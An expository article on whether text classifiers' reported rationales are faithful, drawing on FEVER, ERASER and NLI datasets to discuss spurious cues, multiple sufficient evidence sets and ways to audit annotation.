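# When the sentence a classifier reports is not the one it used: spurious cues and multiple sufficient evidence

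## What an extracted rationale claims about a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. In some tasks, the label should rest on evidence in a document. In automated fact-checking, for example, the classifier receives a claim and a document and answers that the document either supports or refutes the claim. Many such systems also report a rationale, the part of the input (often a single sentence) that the user is meant to take as the reason for the answer.

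The claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages" comes from FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from Wikipedia sentences, altered many of them, and in a separate step looked for sentences that support or refute each one (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*). *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) reprints the text about Crawford, which includes two sentences that support the claim. R1 is "Crawford married four times." R2 describes how the marriages ended, the first three in divorce and the last with the death of her husband Alfred Steele, which adds up to four. Either sentence alone is enough for a person to reach the right label, "supports".

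An evidence set is one or more sentences that together are enough for a person to establish the label, so this document has two. FEVER's annotators used much the same standard, asking themselves whether the sentences they had picked would, on their own, give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. The sentences they marked are the annotated rationale. Since no classifier was involved, this rationale can only describe what is enough for a human reader, not what a classifier did.

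When a system answers "supports" and displays R1, the display also implies that R1 determined the answer. That can be false even when the answer is right and R1 is good evidence for it.

### Two ways to obtain a rationale

The first way is to let a classifier read the whole input, take its answer, and work out afterwards which parts mattered. This is a post-hoc explanation. A well-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to work with any classifier at all. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on every copy, and records the probability it gives to the label. It then fits a much simpler model to those results, a weighted sum over at most *K* words, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

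$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the classifier, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the original text *x*, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error *g* makes in imitating *f* near *x*, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The words with the largest weights become the rationale. All of this is an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the classifier behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to *x*, there may be no faithful explanation of this form to find.

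The second way is to build the rationale into the classifier. In Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, the model has two parts. A selector (they call it the generator) reads the whole text and picks some of the words. A predictor (their encoder) sees only those words and produces the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write such a select-then-predict classifier as

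$$m(x) = m_p\big(m_s(x) \odot x\big)$$

where the selector $m_s$ outputs a one for each word to keep and a zero for each word to hide, and the predictor $m_p$ works on what is left.

Lei and colleagues gave their model no annotated rationales to learn from. It learned from the correct answers *y* alone, by minimising

$$\lVert m_p(z \odot x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t \lvert z_t - z_{t-1} \rvert$$

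where *z* is the selector's string of ones and zeros. The first term is the error of a prediction made from the selected words only, so the selection has to be sufficient. The second term charges for every word kept. The third charges for every switch between keeping and hiding, which pushes the selector towards whole phrases.

Lei and colleagues tested this on beer reviews whose writers had scored each beer's look, smell, palate and taste. For look, 96.3% of the words that the better version selected were in sentences that annotators had labelled as being about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a model that picked words by attention (the weights with which a neural network combines the words it reads) and 38.3% for a simple classifier over words and word pairs. In the raw data, the scores for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for the smell helped predict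 the score for look. Lei and colleagues worried that this would confuse the model, so they trained it on a subset in which the scores were less correlated. Praise for the smell is a spurious cue here because it predicts the label in the dataset without being evidence for it.

The select-then-predict design guarantees only that the predictor did not use the words the selector hid. The predictor may not have used everything it was shown. In fact-checking, it has to see the claim as well as the selected sentence, and it may answer from the claim alone. The selector has read the whole document and may already have made the decision before it passes anything on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still has to be verified, and that warning applies here.

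### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is faithful if the classifier relied on it for this decision. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not the classifier relied on it. Researchers had often conflated the two, and Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* is largely an argument for keeping them separate. Under a definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), an explanation can likewise contain the correct argument for the task and still wrongly describe how the model decided.

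The table covers four hypothetical classifiers that all receive the Crawford claim and document. We assume we know what each one relied on, though in practice this is hard to find out.

| Classifier | Relied on | Reports | Answer | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | R1 | R1 | correct | yes | yes |
| B | R2 | R1 | correct | yes | no |
| C | the claim's wording only | R1 | correct | yes | no |
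| D | the claim's wording only | the claim's wording | correct | no | yes |

A user cannot tell A, B and C apart, because all three give the same right answer and show the same good sentence, which the annotators also marked. A developer can easily build B or C by accident, for example by adding a separate component that has learned from annotators which sentences people like to see as evidence. That component will display R1 regardless of what happened inside the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg use a similar method, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations, as their example of one that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful.

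The difference appears when the document changes. If we edit only R1 to give Crawford two marriages, only A changes its answer. If we edit only R2, only B does. If we edit both, C and D still label the claim as supported, although the document now contradicts it.

B and C are both unfaithful, but C's problem is much more serious. B has a sound reason and reports a different sound one, while C has no sound reason and reporting R1 hides this. D is exactly as bad a fact-checker as C, but its rationale is faithful, and anyone who reads it can see that the document played no part. A faithful rationale may therefore look absurd, because it shows the classifier's actual reason, which may be a bad one.

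Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case much like D. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right, so it would have looked fit for use on accuracy alone. But LIME's explanation of one of its answers highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data support this explanation, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the Atheism class.

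Real models will seldom fit neatly into one row. A classifier might rely mostly on R1 and a little on R2 and the claim's wording. Jacovi and Goldberg make a related argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it always loses something, and every method would eventually fail a strict yes-or-no test.

### The ERASER datasets

Much of the evidence on rationales comes from one benchmark, ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning). DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven existing datasets into a common format, each with labels and annotated rationales. Three of them matter most for sentence-level evidence. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words and punctuation marks.

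| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Average length | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | does the document support or refute the claim? | 97,957 | 327 | nearly always one sentence is enough; alternatives may exist |
| MultiRC | is this answer to a question about the passage true or false? | 24,029 | 303 | always two or more sentences together |
| Movies | is this film review positive or negative? | 1,600 | 774 | marked phrases, nearly nine per review |

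ERASER's version of FEVER is narrower than the original. DeYoung and colleagues removed the label for claims that Wikipedia can neither support nor refute, along with claims whose support is spread over more than one document. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) reports that FEVER's annotators often missed valid evidence. Movies differs from the other two datasets because a review usually contains both praise and complaint, and so includes real evidence for the wrong label.

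### Why accuracy and agreement with annotators do not settle it

In the Crawford table, accuracy is the same in every row, and agreement with the annotators is the same for A, B and C, so readers cannot tell from either number which classifier relied on what it reported. Results on ERASER show the same problem in trained models.

Glockner and colleagues built a fact-checker that answers from a single selected sentence, and trained one version with annotated rationales and one without. Accuracy on FEVER was 90.7% with them and 90.1% without. Agreement with the annotators, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 91.9 with them and 79.7 without, because the version trained with rationales more often selects a sentence the annotators marked. When the best model of each kind gave the same label, they chose the same sentence in 86% of cases. Both versions are built to predict from only the claim and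 the sentence they display, so the lower agreement is not evidence that a model displays one sentence and answers from another.

DeYoung and colleagues report a more extreme pair. They trained Lei's select-then-predict model on FEVER, again with and without annotated rationales. The model trained with rationales scored 0.719 (out of 1) on the labels and 0.218 on overlap with the annotators' evidence, while the one trained without them scored 0.718 and 0.000. The second model got about as many claims right even though its predictor received essentially none of the marked evidence, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The zero overlap is a warning sign, but it doesn't show whether the rationale accurately reports a bad reason or misreports the reason the model used.

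Agreement with annotators can also rank explanations of the same model in the wrong order. On Movies, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention and LIME as ways of scoring the words that a single classifier had read. Attention agreed better with the annotators (0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259). But LIME's top-scoring words had more influence on the answer, since deleting them lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.187, against 0.129 for attention's. On FEVER, LIME did better on both measures, so the two sometimes favor the same method, but this can't be assumed in advance. The field still measures plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, scores plausibility by overlap with annotators and faithfulness by such changes in confidence.

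Asking people to judge whether a rationale is faithful does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether a rationale matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the rationale. They also object to measuring faithfulness against correct labels, because explanations have to work for wrong answers too. A faithful rationale for a wrong answer may have to look wrong, and a test that rewards good evidence would penalize it.

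### Three uses and what each needs

How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on how someone uses it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations*, Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses: disputing a model's decision, debugging the model and taking its advice.

Someone who disputes a decision can say that the model wrongly ignored a passage, or that the passage it used does not justify the outcome. Both objections presuppose that the rationale is faithful, and the first also needs it to be complete, since otherwise the model may have used the "ignored" passage. Suppose Crawford's biographer shows that R1 is an error. The objection works against A but fails against B and C, because their answers never depended on R1, and the biographer has no way to know that. Jacovi and Goldberg's other paper has a more serious example, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together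 with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

A developer debugging a model needs to know whether it used the wrong part of the input or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, because the two errors need different repairs. For this purpose, a rationale has to be faithful but doesn't have to be plausible. D's rationale shows the developer where the fault is, while C's gives no reason to suspect one.

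Advice is the mixed case. If the user only wants to check the verdict, R1 is enough, however the system reached that verdict, because R1 is true, sufficient and readable. People do seem to want evidence for this purpose. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 crowdworkers decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they rated this evidence the most useful information they had, whether the system was right or wrong and whether or not it also gave an explanation. But the evidence consisted of whole documents given to the system, so the study addresses how useful evidence is to readers, not which sentences drove the verdict.

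Users also rely on a rationale to decide how far to trust the system, and for that it has to be faithful. A rationale can improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions with the highlights but would learn nothing true about how the model decides. Similarly, someone who sees C display R1 gains a correct belief about Joan Crawford but a mistaken one about the classifier. They may then trust the classifier on a claim whose wording suggests the wrong answer.

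## Checking the dataset for several sufficient evidence sets

A classifier can show one sufficient sentence while relying on another only if the document contains at least two, so anyone judging its rationales needs to know how often documents in the dataset do. FEVER is a good dataset to check first because its format allows alternative evidence sets and its creators measured how many they had missed.

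### How FEVER records and scores alternatives

FEVER's annotators read down the introduction of a Wikipedia page. Whenever a sentence was enough to support or refute the claim, they saved it and read on. If a sentence was only part of the evidence, they added the others it needed and saved the combination. Thorne and colleagues illustrate this in their guidelines with the claim "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732." They treat sentence 1, which calls Washington a politician and soldier, as enough on its own, which is odd because the sentence as printed has no birth year. Sentences 2 and 3, one about his command of the Continental Army and one with his birth date, are enough together. The claim has two evidence sets, {1} and {2, 3}.

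A system gets credit for a claim if its label is right and the sentences it returns include at least one complete set. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, a successor to FEVER that adds tables, write this rule as

$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \text{ and } E \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } E \in \mathbb{E} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}$ the system's label, $\hat{E}$ the evidence it returned, and $\mathbb{E}$ the collection of annotated sets. They impose no penalty for extra sentences, because the annotation is unlikely to be exhaustive and a penalty would fall on good evidence that nobody had marked. Instead, they cap the number of sentences a system may return at five.

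The rule accepts any of the alternative evidence sets, but it is lenient about what else a system returns. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* reports that in the 2018 competition, the second- and third-place systems found a complete set for 83% and 85% of claims, but only 22% and 24% of the sentences they returned were in the annotated evidence. A good FEVER score therefore shows only that the output included adequate evidence.

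We can only say that between about 15% and 32% of claims have more than one recorded evidence set. Thorne and colleagues report that 31.75% of claims have more than one evidence sentence, and *Answering while Summarizing* (2019) reports 27.3% for the supported and refuted claims in the development data. Neither figure is the share with more than one set, because two sentences may be alternatives or parts of the same set. But Thorne and colleagues also report that 16.82% of claims need several sentences in combination. That leaves about 15% of claims that have several sentences but don't need to combine them, so these must have more than one set.

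Some FEVER claims have many evidence sets. Aly and colleagues count 296,712 sets in the dataset, an average of 2.2 for each supported or refuted claim. FEVEROUS has 94,910 sets for 87,026 claims across its training, development and test data, so at most 9% of its claims can have more than one. Its annotators could record up to three sets per claim, but its claims are more than twice as long as FEVER's, and a longer claim is less likely to be fully supported in two separate places.

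### What the annotators missed

These figures cover only the sets that annotators recorded. Thorne and colleagues state that complete annotation is "not feasible". Evidence could come from the introduction of any Wikipedia page, and annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. If they found several equally relevant sentences while adding supporting sentences, such as entries in a list of films, they were instructed to select only the first.

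To measure how much evidence the ordinary annotators had missed, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for every usable sentence for 1% of the data, with no suggested time limit. Measured against the experts' selections, the ordinary annotators' selections had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%. The experts agreed with nearly everything the ordinary annotators had marked, but the ordinary annotators had missed more than a quarter of the evidence. A few easy claims account for much of the missing evidence, so the recall figure doesn't mean that a quarter of claims lack an evidence set. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", the expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films.

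*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* describes a second check. After the competition, three organisers and volunteers from the teams read evidence that the systems had returned but the annotators had not marked. They collected 1,003 annotations on 618 claims. For claims already labelled as supported or refuted, they found 308 new evidence sets: 280 single sentences and 28 groups of two or more. The single sentences matter most here, because a classifier could use one of them alone while displaying a different sentence.

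Dividing 308 by 618 does not give the share of FEVER claims with a missing evidence set, because one claim can account for several new sets and the 618 include claims originally labelled as ones Wikipedia could not settle. The sampling is a bigger problem. The organisers sampled from the 18,846 claims that at least one system had got wrong, with probability proportional to the number of systems that had failed on each claim. A system also fails under the FEVER score when it gives the right label and returns good evidence that the annotators overlooked, so claims with missing evidence were especially likely to enter the sample.

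The organisers also favored evidence from the better systems, which probably raised the yield further. But the volunteers read only what some system had returned, so they could not find evidence that every system had missed. The published numbers are not enough to correct for any of these effects. They show that missing sets are common among the claims that systems fail on, but not how common they are in the whole dataset.

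### Sufficient and exhaustive annotation

DeYoung and colleagues call an annotated rationale sufficient if it justifies the label, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence for the label. We call the second kind exhaustive, to avoid confusion with the comprehensiveness score, which measures a model's response to a deletion. For the Crawford claim, R1 alone is a sufficient rationale, but an exhaustive one must include both R1 and R2.

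Three of ERASER's datasets did not meet the second standard, so DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive annotation of some test documents: 200 film reviews from Movies, 199 documents from BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages) and 125 articles from Evidence Inference (reports of clinical trials). The medical professionals who annotated the trial reports took an average of 31 minutes per article.

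The counts for validation data give a rough idea of how much evidence the original annotation left out. In Evidence Inference, the number of marked passages per question rose from 1.3 in the original annotation to 5.0 in the exhaustive one, and the marked share of the text rose from 1.38% to 4.47%. In Movies, the marked share rose from 7.45% to 19.10%, partly because the average highlight nearly doubled in length. The number of highlights per review rose less, from 7.6 to 11.8. These comparisons are rough because the exhaustive annotation covers fewer documents than the original in both datasets.

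DeYoung and colleagues did not re-annotate FEVER, which they list among the datasets whose rationales are "more or less" exhaustive by default. Glockner and colleagues, who use the same version of the data, say it has no exhaustive rationale annotation.

The first view has some support. ERASER pairs each claim with a single document of about 12 sentences, so evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia no longer counts. The original annotators also had instructions to read to the end of the page. Members of DeYoung's team annotated 24 of the documents themselves and compared the results with the existing rationales, finding a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.86. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) combined claims from FEVER and two other datasets into a benchmark that accepts any complete evidence set. They inspected random samples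 and judged the annotated sets exhaustive, though they had first selected the claims for variety.

But 24 documents are very few, and a short page can still contain a list of films. It is safer to work from Glockner's position that an unmarked sentence in FEVER is not necessarily one that an annotator read and rejected. The counts of marked evidence also disagree. DeYoung and colleagues count 146,856 evidence statements for 97,957 training claims, or 1.5 per claim, while Glockner and colleagues list an average of 1.0 rationales per claim for the same data. Anyone using this version should count the sets again.

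### What agreement measures when several sentences suffice

Suppose a document contains *k* sentences that each suffice to determine the label, and annotators have marked all of them. A classifier uses one of them and reports one, choosing each independently and at random. Every report matches the annotation, but the classifier reports the sentence it used with probability 1/*k*, so only 1/*k* of the reports are faithful.

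Suppose the annotators marked only one of the *k* sentences, and a second classifier always reports the sentence it used. If it is equally likely to use any of the *k* sentences, its report matches the annotation 1/*k* of the time, even though all its reports are faithful. More generally, if the annotators marked *m* of the *k* sentences, both classifiers have an expected agreement of *m*/*k*, so we cannot tell them apart by agreement.

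| Sufficient sentences (*k*) | Marked (*m*) | Agreement, either classifier | Faithful reports if it reports what it used | Faithful reports if it reports at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 100% | 25% |

Marking every sufficient sentence instead of just one changes only the agreement column. It keeps a faithful classifier from being wrongly penalized for reporting a sufficient sentence that would otherwise have been left unmarked, but it doesn't help detect an unfaithful classifier.

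Random choice is a simplification. If the classifier uses sentence *i* with probability $p_i$ and independently reports it with probability $q_i$, the share of faithful reports is $\sum_i p_i q_i$. Suppose there are two sentences, and the classifier uses the earlier one 90% of the time and reports the earlier one 90% of the time. Then 82% of its reports are faithful (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although the report doesn't depend on which sentence was used. If it instead reports the later sentence 90% of the time, the share falls to 18%. Spurious cues also lower the share. If a cue determines a share *c* of the answers and the classifier reports one of the *k* sentences at random, only (1 − *c*)/*k* of the reports are faithful, even though agreement with exhaustive annotation is still 100%.

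An average over the whole dataset can hide unfaithful reports on claims with several sufficient evidence sets. If 80% of claims have one sufficient sentence and 20% have two, a classifier that always uses a sufficient sentence, but picks at random which sufficient sentence to report, is faithful on 90% of all claims and only 50% of those with two. Results for claims with several sets are therefore worth reporting separately.

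### Scoring against the nearest set

Once a dataset has several sets per claim, the scoring has to respect them. Glockner and colleagues compare the model's selection with whichever annotated set it resembles most:

$$\max_{E \in \mathbb{E}} \; \frac{2\,|\hat{E} \cap E|}{|\hat{E}| + |E|}$$

The fraction is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A model that selects R1 for the Crawford claim scores 1, since R1 is a complete set. If we merged R1 and R2 into one reference set, the same selection would score 0.67 because it leaves out a sentence the model didn't need. A model that returned R1 with four irrelevant sentences would get full credit under the FEVER rule but 0.33 here.

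Merging evidence sets is still common. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that FEVER and similar datasets collect sets from several annotators and use their union as training labels, which leads models to favor recall. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) also defines a claim's evidence in ERASER's FEVER as the union of its annotated groups. A union suits a study that wants all the relevant text, but it doesn't preserve which sentences belong together. In the Washington example, a model that returned only sentence 2 would have perfect precision against the union, even though that sentence doesn't include a birth date.

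Some newer benchmarks keep the structure. *The Missing Complement* (2026), on coding agents, records interchangeable sources for one fact separately from complete alternative solutions, because a flat union would accept a mixture of pieces from different solutions. However, the number of sets can overstate how much independent evidence a claim has. In the benchmark by Alt and colleagues, claims from FEVER have 2.1 sets on average and those from WiCE, a dataset of naturally occurring Wikipedia claims, have 4.9. Each WiCE set combines one supporting sentence for each part of the claim, so a claim with two parts and two possible sentences for each has four heavily overlapping sets.

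Nearest-set scoring still depends on which sets annotators found. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on product information, compares a model's citations with annotated acceptable sets and does not judge the meaning of newly proposed sets. *MiniVer-V* (2026) has one reference set for each of its 195 short videos, with an average of 3.7 pieces of evidence from a pool of 28. A different selection from the pool might work equally well, but a comparison with the reference alone would count it as an error.

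### An audit procedure

A modest audit can estimate how many claims have several sets and how many sets the annotation lacks.

1. Draw claims and their documents at random. Do not start from the model's errors, for the reason that spoils the shared-task rate. With 200 documents, an observed share of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way.
2. Have at least two people independently mark every sentence or combination that would be enough by itself, without time pressure, and pool their sets. Record which label each set supports, since *Ev2R* (2024) notes that FEVER sometimes has one set that supports a claim and another that refutes it.
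3. Delete one set and ask new readers to label the claim from the remaining text, with "cannot tell" as an option. If they still reach the original label, the document probably contains another sufficient set. Then delete all the known sets. If readers still reach the label, either the annotators missed something or the readers are relying on the claim's wording or their own knowledge. A control group that sees only the claim helps to separate these explanations.
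4. Score the classifier's rationales against the nearest set, and have someone read each reported sentence that matches none. Add the valid ones to the annotation and score again.

In the Crawford example, readers can still count the marriages from R2 when R1 is deleted, but they should answer "cannot tell" when both are deleted. If the sets overlap, as {a, b} and {a, c} do, deleting the first also removes a from the second, so readers should see each set on its own as well. This check also catches sets that were never sufficient. When Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 FEVER examples, most of the faulty ones had the right label but too little evidence.

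Annotators also tend to divide the evidence differently. In FEVEROUS, pairs of annotators chose identical evidence for only 42% of claims. For another 27%, one annotator chose everything the other did and more, and Aly and colleagues suspect that some annotators had combined two alternative sets into one. Deleting one sentence from a set and checking whether the rest is still enough can reveal such cases.

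The wording of the instructions also affects what annotators mark. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, gave crowdworkers different instructions for the same short texts. The shortest highlights came from an instruction to mark a word if removing it would lower the reader's confidence in the answer. This instruction would fail badly on redundant evidence. If either R1 or R2 is removed, the other remains, so a reader who followed the instruction literally might mark neither. Annotators in an audit should instead judge whether a sentence would be enough if it were the only evidence.

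Before comparing audits, it helps to check what their percentages count. *MATRI* (2026), on a maternal health assistant, reports that only 5.0% of the passages in its completeness check turned out to be new evidence. If each question had 20 such passages, that rate would mean an average of one missed passage per question.

Another option is to build several sufficient evidence sets into the dataset from the start. For *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, people wrote every task by hand and checked that two different combinations of records lead to the same answer. The experimenter then knows of at least two sufficient combinations before running any model, but results on documents written for a test may not carry over to documents written for other purposes.

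## Checking whether labels can be predicted without the evidence

The wording of some claims predicts their label. If most training claims that contain "did not" are false, a fact-checker can answer "refutes" whenever those words appear, without using the document. It may still display a sentence that does refute the claim, which makes it another case of classifier C from the Crawford table. A developer can check whether a dataset allows this before training the classifier that users will see.

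### How annotators' habits become cues

The best-known cases come from natural language inference (NLI), a task close to fact-checking. Given a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 pairs, crowdworkers saw an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

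*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) traces many spurious cues to the shortcuts these workers took. To write an entailed sentence, workers made the premise more general, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a descriptive detail. For a contradiction, they negated something or chose an activity, such as sleeping, that rules out most others. "Cat" also predicts contradiction, probably because many captions describe dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their worked example, about two dogs in a field, offered "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral one.

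Even length is a cue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Most cue words are fairly rare, but some predict the label perfectly. Jaimes (2025) found in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labeled contradiction.

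FEVER has a similar problem, because its annotators could easily turn a true claim into a false one by adding a negation.

### Training on the claim alone

The simplest check is to hide the evidence, train a classifier on what is left, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues did this with fastText, a simple classifier over words and word pairs. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right from the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for guessing. It got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more genres, compared with about 35% for guessing.

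Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ran the same check on FEVER with BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text. BERT predicted the three labels from the claim alone with 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the leading system from the 2018 competition, reached 69.7% with the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports results for only the supported and refuted claims, which are the ones ERASER keeps. RoBERTa, BERT's successor, reached 79.1% on these from the claim alone and 92.2% from the claim and evidence together.

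To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues ranked each phrase *w* for each label *l* by local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w, l) = p(w, l) \cdot \log\frac{p(l \mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is large when the label is much more common with the phrase than without it. The factor in front is the share of all phrase occurrences that are *w* with label *l*, and it keeps very rare phrases from topping the list. For "refutes", the top phrases were mostly negations:

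| Phrase | Share with label "refutes", training data | Same, development data |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |

Only about 20% of the training claims have that label. The development data contain the same cues, so a good score on held-out data from the same source does not show that a classifier ignores them.

A classifier may score well on claims alone because it learned cues from the dataset or because it remembers facts from pretraining. Schuster and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by training an older model, InferSent, on claims alone. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones, so most of its success came from patterns in FEVER itself. For someone judging a rationale, remembered facts are no better than cues, because in both cases the displayed sentence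 did not produce the answer. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019. A fact-checker that relies on what it learned before then will miss her victory even if its document reports it.

A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of spurious cues. Another classifier might pick up cues that the first one did not, and a claim-only classifier cannot use cues that depend on both the claim and the evidence, such as the number of words they share.

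### The symmetric FEVER test set

Schuster and colleagues also built a test set in which the wording of the claim cannot predict the label. They did so by hand, in four steps:

1. Take a claim and its evidence from FEVER, with the label "supports" or "refutes".
2. Write a new claim and new evidence that have the same label but express a contrary fact.
3. Make sure that the original claim with the new evidence has the opposite label, and likewise the new claim with the original evidence.
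4. Keep all four combinations.

One of their examples concerns the actor Tim Roth:

| | Evidence calls Roth English | Evidence calls Roth American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an English actor." | supports (original) | refutes |
| Claim: "Tim Roth is an American actor." | refutes | supports (new) |

Each claim now occurs once with each label. A classifier that ignores the evidence must give the same answer both times, so it gets exactly half of the pairs right, as does a classifier that reads only the evidence. Schuster and colleagues expanded 239 pairs that NSMN had classified correctly to 956. Two people labelled 285 of these and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time.

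All three models that Schuster and colleagues had trained on FEVER did far worse here than on the ordinary development data. NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%, and ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%. The paper is unclear about which pairs the lower figures cover, describing them both as scores on the symmetric test set and as scores on its generated pairs. If they cover all 956 pairs, a classifier that ignored the evidence would score 50%, so the models were barely using it. If they cover only the 717 new pairs, a claim-only classifier that had the originals right would score just a third, because it would fail every time an original claim is paired with new evidence. In that case the models were using the evidence a fair amount, though still much less than their development scores suggest.

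Symmetry also does not rule out every shortcut. In the Tim Roth example, a program that checks whether the claim's nationality word appears in the evidence gets all four pairs right without understanding either sentence. The test is still used. Glockner and colleagues ran their one-sentence fact-checker on it, and the 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* describes a version in which GPT-4 writes the new pairs.

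### Answering multi-sentence questions from one sentence

Some datasets are supposed to require several pieces of evidence together. If one piece is enough, a system can show all the annotated evidence after using only part of it. In 2019, two groups tested whether one piece was enough on HotpotQA, a dataset of 113,000 questions meant to need more than one Wikipedia article.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, trained models that score each sentence separately against the question, so they cannot combine sentences. They then checked whether the top-scoring sentence contained the answer. On HotpotQA, the better model's top sentence did so for 57.2% of questions, against 5.4% for a random choice. On WikiHop, a multiple-choice dataset also meant to require multi-step reasoning, the figures were 66.1% and 6.5%. One question asks where the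 hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. Answering it should take two steps, from the family to the Oberoi Group and from there to Delhi, but the sentence about the head office shares so many words with the question that the first step is unnecessary. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so these figures probably overstate how many questions can be answered from one sentence.

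On WikiHop, Chen and Durrett also tested a model that was given only the question and the candidate answers. It chose correctly 59.7% of the time, while three published systems that were given the documents scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Often only one candidate is the right type, such as the only organisation in a list when the question asks for an employer.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) required a model to produce the answer itself but let it read a whole paragraph. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, two needed and eight irrelevant. A BERT model read each paragraph alone and took its answer from the most promising one. It scored 67.1 F1 (overlap with the correct answer, out of 100), compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard. Graduate students could also often answer without all the evidence.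 On 200 questions that link two paragraphs through a shared entity, they scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two needed paragraphs was missing.

Min and colleagues then read 100 such questions to find out why. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too weak as distractors. For example, a question about an animal's former name is easy if only one paragraph describes an animal. Another 26 had redundant evidence, because part of the question was enough to identify the answer, and 8 were simple questions to begin with. They excluded the other 4 as faulty.

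These cases have different consequences for rationales. A classifier that picks the only animal relies on a spurious cue and fails when a second animal appears. Redundant evidence is a real but smaller evidence set that the annotators did not record separately. It properly supports the label of a classifier that uses it, and a rationale that shows both paragraphs merely shows more evidence than the classifier needed.

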